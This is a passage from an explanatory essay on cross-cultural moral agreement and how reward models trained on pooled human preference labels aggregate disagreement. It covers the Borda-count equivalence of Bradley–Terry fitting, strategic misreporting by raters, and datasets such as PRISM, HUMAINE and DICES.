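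This is strong evidence against Locke, at least for these seven behaviours. But the researchers accepted weak evidence of approval, such as a bare mention of "property rights". Two of the three authors did the main coding. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, often disagreed with them about whether a paragraph contained relevant evidence, but never about whether the people it described approved or disapproved.

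The result also depends on which behaviours were studied. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that every society moralizes sex and the treatment of the dead, which have no obvious connection with cooperation. Curry and his co-authors replied that cooperation might explain more of sexual morality than it seems to, but agreed that researchers understand the subject poorly. Their result therefore covers behaviours that a theory had identified as likely to be approved of everywhere, and leaves out some of the subjects on which people disagree most.

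In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to 256 societies by having a computer count words associated with each value. They found only small differences between regions, but the method is crude. When they checked it against the earlier hand-coding, the program correctly flagged 110 paragraphs about family values but wrongly flagged another 469. It detected fairness in 58% of the original societies, while human coders had found it in 15%.

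The passages that the researchers then read themselves are more informative. Some Pashtun communities encourage children to steal from other houses and see success as a sign of self-reliance. Bedouin herders took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. Alfano and his colleagues think that people in such cases still respect property, but that another value, such as courage, outweighs it. This explanation seems right for the cattle theft but fits the !Kung San of southern Africa less well. According to one ethnographer, they attach no value to fighting and take healers as their heroes. And if every exception counts as one value outweighing another, it is hard to say what evidence could refute the theory.

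### How goods rank

People in different countries also rank values more similarly than one might expect. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, used surveys from 63 countries in which people rated several dozen values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The researchers grouped the values into ten types. On average, people rated benevolence highest and power lowest. Benevolence includes honesty, helpfulness and loyalty. The next highest were self-direction, which means thinking and choosing for oneself, and universalism, which includes equality and social justice.

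They then compared each country's ten averages with those of all the other countries. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of averages rose and fell together exactly. The mean correlation was 0.92 across 13 samples that were at least roughly representative of a country or city, 0.90 for schoolteachers in 56 countries, and 0.91 for students in 54.

The main exception was black African teachers and students, who put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. The African student samples correlated at only 0.73 with the worldwide average but at 0.94 with one another. Answers in some of these samples were less reliable, which explains part of the gap with the worldwide average. But unreliability would not make the African samples resemble each other so closely, so they seem to share a different order of priorities.

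None of the 13 more representative samples came from a black African population. The South African sample consisted of employed white people in the town of Midrand, and it matched the average of the others more closely than any other sample did. A researcher with only those 13 samples would have had good reason to conclude, wrongly, that the ranking was the same everywhere.

Participants rated each value separately and never had to give one up for another, so even the high correlations don't show how people choose when values conflict. For the user who asks whether to take a job abroad while a parent is ill, benevolence favours staying and self-direction favours going. Teachers and students around the world rated these two types of value highest.

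Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies resolve such conflicts, but their impression from the ethnographies was that some put family before the wider group and others did the reverse. The duty to take revenge seemed overwhelming in some societies, while in others it gave way to keeping the peace. People within one tradition also disagree. The philosopher David Wong, in another comment on the study, noted that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should do what is right rather than obey his father.

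For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. They collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The broadcaster KQED reported that people everywhere tended to spare humans over animals, many lives over few and the young over the old.

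The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters, and the strength of these preferences varied between them. A Southern cluster, made up of Latin America and a few European countries such as France and Hungary, had a much stronger preference for sparing the young than an Eastern cluster that included many Asian and Middle Eastern countries. The visitors had chosen to take part, so they were not a representative sample of their countries' populations, and people without internet access could not take part.

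In a follow-up, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) gave 70,000 people three versions of a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the first version, a bystander diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the second, the side track loops back, and only the body of the person on it stops the trolley from reaching the five. In the third, the bystander pushes someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In every country, the sacrifice was most acceptable to participants in the first version and least acceptable in the third.

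However, countries differed substantially in how acceptable people found each sacrifice. People were more likely to reject the sacrifices in places where it is hard to form new relationships, perhaps because someone willing to sacrifice a person for the greater good looks like a risky friend. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, cautioned in a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to call the link causal.

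The difference between how people rank sacrifices and how acceptable they find each one could matter a good deal for a reward model. Raters from any of the 42 countries would probably give the same majority answer when asked which of two sacrifices was worse, but if they had to choose between a response that approves of pushing the person and one that condemns it, the majority answer might depend on the country.

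Rankings also change over time. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries and territories between 1981 and 2022. It found that values had diverged overall, especially those concerning tolerance and self-expression, mostly because high-income Western countries had grown less like the rest of the world.

Wealth doesn't fully explain this. Income per person rose by similar amounts in Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality increased in both places but faster in Canada, so the gap widened. Teaching children to work hard became less important to Canadians and more important to people in Hong Kong. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries have become more alike. A rater from a neighbouring country may therefore be a better stand-in for local people than in 1981, and a rater from a rich Western country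 a worse one.

### Which acts count

Nearly every society in Curry's sample approved of respecting property, but the societies varied considerably in who could own what. Possible owners included men, women, children and chiefs, and possible property included land, movable goods and other people. A slaveholder and an abolitionist may therefore both sincerely say that they respect property while disagreeing about whether a person can be owned.

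Ideas of fairness are just as flexible, even among people from the same place. In their comment on Curry's study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn a sum of money. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought it fairer to divide it equally.

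Economic games show how far ideas about a fair share can differ between societies. In the ultimatum game, one player receives some money and offers part of it to a second player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. A selfish second player would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish first player should offer as little as possible. Hundreds of such experiments had shown that people are less selfish than that, but nearly all the players were university students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, pointed out that the results might look uniform either because people everywhere are alike or only because university students are alike.

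Researchers ran the ultimatum game and similar games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players turned down offers of more than half. Accepting a large gift there obliges the receiver to repay it, so an offer that looks generous to an outsider may be unwelcome. In an earlier account of the project, *Economic Man in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2001), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues concluded that players often behaved in the games as they did in everyday life.

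Societies also differ in what makes an act wrong. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told stories of wrongdoing to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale and the other two Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa. In each story, a man hit someone, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions he did it on purpose or had a motive, and in others he did it by accident (for example, he mistook the bag for his own) or had a reason not to do it. Participants judged how bad the act was, how much punishment he deserved and how it would affect his reputation.

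Overall, the odds of a judgment one point harsher on a five-point scale were about five times higher when an act was intentional. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but the researchers found no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa in Fiji. In parts of the Pacific, people consider it improper to speculate about the reasons for someone else's behaviour, which may be why the Yasawans paid so little attention to intent.

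People in all ten societies judged a man much less harshly for hitting someone who was attacking him, or for hitting someone to get at a bucket he needed to put out a fire. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa also largely excused those who were insane or had misunderstood the situation, while people in Yasawa did not. A man's sincere belief that hitting weak people was good for them did not soften judgments in any of the societies.

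Barrett and his colleagues rejected the strong claim that intentions matter in much the same way everywhere, but accepted the weaker claim that reasons for acting matter to some extent in every society. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that this is close to common sense, because a factor can be universal and still show up differently from place to place. He has a point about the theory, but the variation is what matters for training a model, since a rater in Los Angeles and a rater on Yasawa might choose different responses to a user whose neighbour took her bag by mistake. The samples were also small, with about 32 people per society and four stories each, so the results for any one crime in any one society rest on a few dozen answers at most.

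*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) mapped 150 everyday norms in 90 societies, using answers from 25,422 people. The norms concern which behaviour is appropriate in which situation, such as whether people may laugh out loud in a library. Societies that give priority to care and liberty over purity tend to be more permissive in general, but stricter about behaviour that could bother other people. Norms around the world have on the whole become more permissive over the past two decades, which counts somewhat against the idea that societies are drifting apart.

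### How well the pattern holds

Together, these studies seem to confirm that agreement shrinks as questions become more specific, but part of the difference comes from how the researchers measured agreement. Curry and his colleagues recorded only approval or disapproval, so a society could differ only by reversing the judgment completely. Barrett's team used a five-point scale, which picks up much smaller differences. If Curry's team had been able to measure how strongly each society approved of bravery, they would surely have found variation too. Nobody has yet asked the same people about all three levels.

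The evidence on property avoids this problem because both findings come from the same ethnographies. Approval of respect for property was almost universal, but the rules about who could own what varied. This is the most direct evidence for the pattern, although the researchers only noted the variation in ownership rules and did not count it.

People across cultures also agree about some concrete acts. Every society in Barrett's study excused self-defence, and every country in the 2020 trolley study ranked the three sacrifices in the same order. In their paper's supplement, Curry and colleagues mention older research in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia that found a general consensus on how much various antisocial acts should be tolerated and how severely the authorities should punish them.

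Agreement between cultures must therefore depend on more than how specific a question is. It may also depend on how far local custom determines what an act means. Fending off an attacker is much the same act in Namibia as in California, but handing over 60% of one's money may show generosity in one place and create a debt in another. If so, raters from one country could stand in for others on many quite specific questions, but would be least reliable on gifts, manners, family obligations and other acts whose meaning depends on local custom. None of these studies was designed to test this conjecture.

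### Differences within countries and between them

The comparisons so far have mostly been between averages, which don't show how much people in the same country differ. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined this with three sets of surveys, each of which measured values in a different way. One covered about 42,000 students and teachers in 67 countries, another about 42,000 people in 19 European countries, and the third about 85,000 people in 62 countries.

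Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and concluded that the strong claim that culture determines people's values was wrong. If it were right, people in the same country would give similar answers, and the large differences would be between countries. Only conformity, which black African samples had ranked first in the earlier study, roughly followed this pattern.

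If we know a person's country, we can usually predict little about their answer to any single question about values, but we may be able to predict a lot about their answers to many questions taken together, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose equal numbers of people in two countries answer a question on a numerical scale. Within each country, the answers form a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average) of one point. The two averages are half a point apart, so each lies a quarter of a point from the overall average. The variance between countries is 0.25², or 0.0625, and the variance within each country is 1. Differences between the countries therefore account for 0.0625 / 1.0625, or about 6%, of the total variance.

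The two groups overlap heavily. If you picked one person at random from each country, the person from the country with the lower average would give the higher answer 36% of the time. The best way to guess someone's country from this one answer is to check which side of the midpoint between the two averages it falls on, and you would be right about 60% of the time.

Now suppose there are 40 such questions, all with the same half-point difference, and that each person's answers are independent of one another within each country. Each person's total is the sum of their answers, with every question scored so that the same country has the higher average. The two countries' average totals differ by 40 × 0.5 = 20 points, but the standard deviation of the totals within each country grows only with the square root of the number of questions, to √40, or about 6.3 points. The midpoint between the averages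 is now 10 points, or 1.58 standard deviations, from each, and 94% of a bell curve lies on the correct side of it. Country still explains only 6% of the variance in any one answer, but the 40 answers together identify a person's country 94% of the time.

Real answers aren't independent. Someone who thinks children should be obedient probably also thinks they should respect their elders, so the second answer adds less information than the first. If every pair of answers had a correlation of 0.2 within each country, answers to the same 40 questions would identify a person's country correctly only about 70% of the time, and adding more questions would never raise this much above 71%. Either way, being able to tell which country a rater comes from does not mean that people there think alike.

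The same arithmetic shows when a small difference between countries would change what a model learns. If the numerical answer represents how strongly a person leans towards response a over response b, and everyone above the midpoint chooses a, then about 60% of raters in one country would choose a, compared with 40% in the other. The Bradley–Terry formula would score a 0.4 points higher than b with labels from the first country and 0.4 points lower with labels from the second, even though country explains only about 6% of the variation in how people lean.

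But suppose response a is much better, so that everyone leans towards it by a full point more. Then 89% choose it in one country and 77% in the other, so a wins in both, even though the countries differ exactly as much as before. Raters from one country can still pick the winner for both when most people in each lean the same way, but they may pick the wrong one for the other country when opinion is closely divided.

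Recruiting a mix of ages, incomes and education levels within one country would probably not solve this. Among the nearly 492,000 Moral Machine participants who gave details about themselves, researchers found no marked differences in moral preferences by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion, according to MIT News. The differences between clusters of countries were larger. Henrich and his colleagues likewise found that individual economic and demographic traits did not explain how people played their games, within or across societies. People in one country differ a great deal in what they value, but the categories recruiters usually use to balance a sample seem to capture little of that variation and even less of the variation between countries.

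## What one reward function learns from people who disagree

If 60% of raters in one country prefer response A and 60% of raters in another prefer response B, a reward model trained on their pooled labels still gives each response only one score, because the rater's country is not one of its inputs.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, momentary mistakes, the day of the week and the criterion the rater had in mind. Anthropic's early data combined labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the mixture has no input showing which criterion each label was based on.

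Nearly all preference data has hidden context, so a single set of scores has to combine conflicting judgments. The training formula determines how, whether or not the developer has thought about it.

### Ranking by the share of comparisons won

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her father has died, and the chatbot can reply with one of three condolence messages. Message x is secular, z is religious, and y is neutral. Raters in group A rank them x, y, z, and raters in group B rank them z, y, x. Everyone always picks the message they rank higher. If group A makes up a share p of the raters, each message wins these shares of its comparisons:

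| Message | Against x | Against y | Against z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (secular) | – | p | p | p |
| y (neutral) | 1 − p | – | p | 1/2 |
| z (religious) | 1 − p | 1 − p | – | 1 − p |

The average in the last column is the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it as a voting rule in the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks responses in exactly the order of their Borda counts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

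The proof assumes that labels are unlimited, that every pair of responses is equally likely to come up, and that the model can give each response any score, independently of the others. If some responses come up more often than others, the result still holds with a weighted average.

This holds because each label widens or narrows the gap between two scores, and training settles where these changes cancel out. For any one response, they cancel when its predicted share of wins, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual share. At p = 0.6, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for x, 0 for y and −0.27 for z. These scores predict that 57% of raters will choose x over y and 63% will choose x over z. The true figure is 60% in both cases, so each prediction is wrong but their average is right.

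A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given rival, and therefore a higher predicted average. (For a fair comparison, each response also counts as tying with itself.) Since the predicted averages equal the real ones, the scores put the responses in the same order as the real averages.

### How the pool and the candidates decide the winner

The secular message ranks first when p is above one half, and the religious message ranks first when p is below one half. If group A makes up 60% of a company's raters but only 30% of its users, the reward model will rank the secular message first, although most users would prefer the religious one.

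*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) reports a simulation of a similar problem, in which one party supplied twice as many comparisons as the other. The strategy learned from the pooled comparisons was worse than the best available one, and the gap remained as the smaller party's comparisons increased from 400 to 4,000. A company that knows each rater's group and the groups' true sizes can correct this kind of error by giving group B's labels more weight.

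Now add a garbled message that everyone ranks last. It wins none of its comparisons, whatever p is. Each of the other three gains an easy win, but their order stays the same. A pool made up entirely of group A would therefore identify the garbled message as reliably as the whole population would, while being no use for choosing between x and z on everyone's behalf. (Strictly, the score of a response that never wins would keep falling forever, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores. The theorem still holds.)

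The ranking also depends on which messages are compared. Suppose p = 0.6 again, without the garbled message, but the language model has written two more religious messages that everyone considers slightly worse than z. Message x still wins 60% of its comparisons. But z now wins 70%, because it always beats the two weaker versions, so it ranks first even though most raters prefer x to z.

Halpern and colleagues think such near-duplicates are common, because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. They describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. If the three religious messages shared the weight of one, x would rank first again. But somebody has to decide which responses are near-duplicates. A promise to pray for the family and a statement that the father is in heaven might seem interchangeable to an atheist but not to a believer.

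Reinforcement learning then magnifies small differences in score. Suppose the language model starts out equally likely to write x, y or z, and the penalty for moving away from that starting point has a strength τ of 0.1. With scores of 0.27, 0 and −0.27, the best model under this penalty writes the secular message 93% of the time, even though 40% of the raters ranked it last.

### Strength of preference

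Suppose each person's first choice is worth 1 to them, the neutral message y 0.9 and their last choice 0. At p = 0.6, the mean values are 0.6 for x, 0.9 for y and 0.4 for z. Everyone would be nearly as happy with y as with their favourite, yet the reward model ranks x first.

Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour widely acceptable responses over polarizing ones, and that its critics complain of blandness. But the Borda count doesn't always choose the compromise. Here, y can at best tie for first, and only when the groups are exactly equal. Reweighting the raters can't help, because it only changes p.

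A better method couldn't recover the mean values from these labels either. Suppose the neutral message, y, were worth only 0.1 to everyone. Each person would rank the messages as before, so the labels wouldn't change, but y would have the lowest mean value instead of the highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses by their mean value, even with unlimited data.

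They also found that the reward model does rank responses by mean value if each rater's departures from the mean are independent from one response to the next and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every response. The single value standard assumes roughly these conditions. They don't hold for the condolence messages, because the people who like x most also like z least.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US scheme for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This spares the majority a small annoyance but may leave a poorer student without the information she needs to afford college. However, giving less weight to intense preferences can also be a safeguard, since a system that catered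 to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

The condolence example depends on raters always choosing the option they prefer. Real people probably choose less consistently when they barely prefer one option, and in that case the labels contain some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose each rater follows their own Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in value multiplied by 5. Someone in group A then picks x over y only 62% of the time, but y over z 99% of the time. At p = 0.6, y now beats both of the others and ranks first. If raters picked their favourite over y nine times out of ten, x would rank first again.

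Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used this more forgiving assumption to work out how much average value a method can lose. In their worst case, a small minority cares intensely about one response while the majority mildly prefers the others, and the two balance so that every comparison splits evenly. No method can then identify the response the minority cares about.

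With the same multiplier of 5 and one comparison per person, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average when there are many responses. Gölz and colleagues' guarantee for RLHF is about 16%, but only when the model is free to move away from its starting point. If a penalty keeps the model close to that point, RLHF can do far worse, particularly when raters mostly compared responses that the starting model rarely writes. DPO has the same weaknesses.

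A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the 40% guarantee in both settings. It uses no scores and trains a model whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any permitted rival. But it can't recover information missing from the labels. When each condolence rater always chooses the same way, x beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so Nash learning picks x too.

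A company could ask raters to score responses instead of choosing between them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted by least squares to people's true values would give each response the mean of those values. In practice, averaging raters' scores requires a 9 from one rater to mean as much as a 9 from another. Graeber would have doubted that people share such a scale for goods like piety and candour.

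### Options people cannot compare

Some raters may not have a preference. A rater who was raised religious but no longer believes may find x honest and z comforting, and be unable to weigh honesty against comfort. The form requires an answer, so she picks one more or less at random, and her label looks the same as one from a rater who found the messages equally good.

A slightly higher fee doesn't settle the painter's choice. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) calls this kind of check the small improvement test, and it distinguishes incomparability from indifference. Ordinary preference data can't distinguish them because raters have no way to say that they can't compare two responses. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls the current procedure "flawed from the start" for this reason, and says forced choices can make a fully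 rational person look irrational.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) treats "equally good" and "can't compare" as separate answers. It cites a 2022 experiment in which people who could put off a decision chose more consistently than people who had to decide. Some of the apparent noise in preference labels may therefore come from forms that force a choice. But tired raters may press a "can't compare" button to save effort, and the chatbot still has to say something to the grieving user.

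### Reasons to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward dishonesty, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that preference labels have the same problem. At p = 0.6, honest labels give group B its last choice. If everyone in group B pretends to prefer y to z, the neutral message, y, beats z every time and wins 40% of its comparisons with x. Its average win rate rises to 70%, ahead of x at 60%, and group B gets a message worth 0.9 to it instead of 0.

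In this case the lie also raises the mean value for everyone. But group A can respond by pretending to prefer z to y, which puts x back in first place. The company would then learn very little from the labels about what anybody thinks of y.

A contractor who judges isolated pairs has little reason to do this and little chance of succeeding. The worry is more realistic when a company trains on feedback from its users, because an organized campaign could tell its supporters how to vote.

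### Other voting rules

The Borda count is one of many ways to combine rankings, and the others have problems too. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. The Borda count puts C first. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which starts from majority preferences and drops the narrowest when they form a cycle, puts B first.

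The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's views of those two, it must follow one person's ranking. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should deliberately choose who gives feedback, what form it takes, and how to combine it.

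Some developers have in effect chosen a different rule by keeping only the majority's label for each pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. For the condolence messages, the labels would be identical whether group A made up 51% of the raters or 99%.

Real reward models also depart from the theorem because they can't score each response independently. They calculate scores from features of the text, so changing one score affects others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a model that scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank b above a even when every rater prefers a, which the Borda count never does.

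Suppose someone edits a condolence message so that it is slightly more religious and much better phrased. Group B prefers the new version because it is more religious, and group A prefers it because the better phrasing outweighs the added religious content. But if most comparisons in the data were disputes about religion, the fitted model may penalize religious content heavily and give almost no weight to phrasing. It would then score the edited message lower, even though both groups prefer it.

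More flexible models don't necessarily fix this. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the failure can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width. For weighted sums, they could rule out the failure if the comparisons covered every direction of difference between responses equally and further assumptions held, but the model could still overrule a majority.

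These proofs show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that unanimity is rare among large groups of raters. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) ran tests on real data that recorded who gave each label. Their method, which penalizes a model for contradicting unanimous or majority preferences, reduced contradictions by only 16% compared with ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting.

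### Learning a range of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge the response.

They tested the method on Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. One version estimates a mean and a variance for each response's score. When they trained it on helpfulness labels alone, differences between the texts accounted for 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for the mixture. The method therefore detected that the mixed labels followed different criteria, without any record of which criterion each label followed.

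The researchers then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A version of the new method that spreads probability over a fixed set of scores did so for 32% at first, but this fell to 13% when the researchers judged each response by a score near the bottom of its range. This version correctly identified the more helpful answer 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

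The loss of accuracy was small, but a wide range doesn't show who disagrees or why, and the hidden context in this test was a rating criterion, not the raters' culture. If the ranges were right, judging each message by the lowest value in its range would also favour the neutral condolence message, whose lowest value is 0.9, over the others, whose lowest value is 0. But raters whose choices are perfectly consistent give the same labels whether y is worth 0.9 or 0.1 to them, so those labels can't guarantee that the ranges are right.

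### One reward for each group

Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group of raters. One would rank the secular message first, and the other the religious message. If the chatbot always knew which group a user belonged to, every user would get a message worth 1 to them. But a wrong guess gives a grieving person the message they like least. The chatbot would have to guess correctly more than nine times in ten to do better than sending everyone the neutral message.

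Halpern and colleagues describe other ways to use a set of reward models, such as showing the user several responses or picking a reward model at random in proportion to its group's size. Random choice preserves variety, which may be useful for creative writing, but it does badly here. With groups of 60% and 40%, the mean value would be 0.52.

The company also has to find the groups. It can sort raters by country or religion, but these categories may miss much of the disagreement, and drawing their boundaries raises the problems Graeber described. It can also look for patterns in the labels, but not if it has only isolated, anonymous comparisons. For example, when the condolence groups are equal in size, raters split evenly on every pair, as they would if they were all choosing at random.

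Several labels from the same person can reveal the difference. A rater who picks x over y will also pick y over z if she belongs to group A, whereas a coin-tosser's first answer doesn't help predict her second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough under extra assumptions. The InstructGPT raters ranked at least four responses at a time, so their data linked several choices by the same person, but a reward model with a single u doesn't use those links.

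A company can also personalize the reward without sorting people into groups. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, which learns a few reward components that capture how raters differ. Each person's reward is a mixture of these components. A handful of labels may be enough to estimate a new user's mixture. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see, and they note calls to limit it.

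Personalization also depends on who the original raters were. If they all belonged to group A, the components would capture differences within group A, such as whether people like long messages or short ones. There might then be no mixture of those components that put the religious message first, however much feedback a user from group B gave the chatbot.

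## Studies that show AI responses to different groups of raters

Most preference data can't show how often groups of raters prefer different responses, because it includes only one label for each pair of responses, which sometimes combines several raters' labels. Raters do often disagree, though. In *Position*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors.

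A few research teams have recorded who gave each label, so their data can show whether people of the same country, age or ethnicity tend to agree.

### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the study with the widest reach, covers 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research. They matched the British and American samples roughly to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries.

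Before talking to any model, participants used a slider to rate how important various qualities were in an AI, from 0 to 100. Mean ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89, with most answers near the top of the scale. Value alignment had a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Its ratings roughly followed a bell curve, so about one person in six rated it below 28 and about as many rated it above 80.

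People therefore agreed that a chatbot should be accurate and write well, but disagreed on whether its values matter. However, the questions were abstract, which tends to produce agreement. After each conversation, participants also rated how much each quality had influenced their choice of response, and these ratings were only weakly related to what they had earlier said was important.

The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The researchers did not tell participants what makes an answer good.

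Kirk and colleagues then ranked the models by how often each beat the others, both overall and by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. The rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr did well on controversial subjects but not in conversations that could be about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

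Some of the regional differences in model rankings may be due to chance. The British and American samples made up at least 600 of the 1,500 participants, leaving at most 900 for all the other regions. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random, the results were so noisy that they could barely separate the top ten models. Participants also chose their own topics, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. A model that answered questions about abortion badly could therefore rank lower in the United States even if people everywhere preferred the same kinds of answers.

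### Choosing a model on behalf of others

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew participants at random, selected the model they rated highest on average, and measured how satisfied other people would be with it. They repeated this many times with groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 from the representative samples, and with groups of 100 that contained only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over.

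Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the American sample, groups of 100 men also made worse choices for the population than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people made slightly better choices than representative groups for the population as a whole, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred them, but they made worse choices for people who weren't white.

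No model came close to pleasing everyone. Among American participants, the most popular model had a 45% chance of getting the highest rating when it appeared with three others picked at random. That is well above the 25% expected if all four were equally popular, but participants still preferred another model more than half the time.

That doesn't mean more than half of Americans had different values from the rest. The quality of a model's answers varies from one question to the next, so even people with identical tastes wouldn't always choose the same model. Style also affected the ratings. Participants gave lower scores to answers that refused to engage, and somewhat lower scores to answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". But refusals, length and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

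PRISM has other limits as a guide to the world's preferences. Every participant spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer. They collected the data in November and December 2023, and the models are now out of date, so the particular rankings matter less than how much they changed.

### A larger study with newer models

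Prolific's researchers have since run a much bigger study called HUMAINE. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to talk to two models at once and compare them. The 28 models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, both from 2025.

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, and the researchers estimated a 95.6% probability that it was the best model. People's preferences differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

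This qualifies PRISM's findings, because it suggests that a rater pool can misrepresent its own country. OpenAI's and Anthropic's early pools had few older raters, so both companies may have missed these differences in taste. Age made no marked difference in the Moral Machine experiment, so it may affect conversational preferences more than moral judgments.

HUMAINE can't show whether culture matters more than age, because all its participants lived in two rich English-speaking countries. So it doesn't replace PRISM's evidence on other regions, though that evidence is older and more limited.

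### Which answers are safe

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents raters' judgments of whether a chatbot's answers were safe in conversations where people had tried to provoke it into an unsafe reply. One part of the dataset has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 104 Americans. The other has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States. Most datasets have three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to compare groups.

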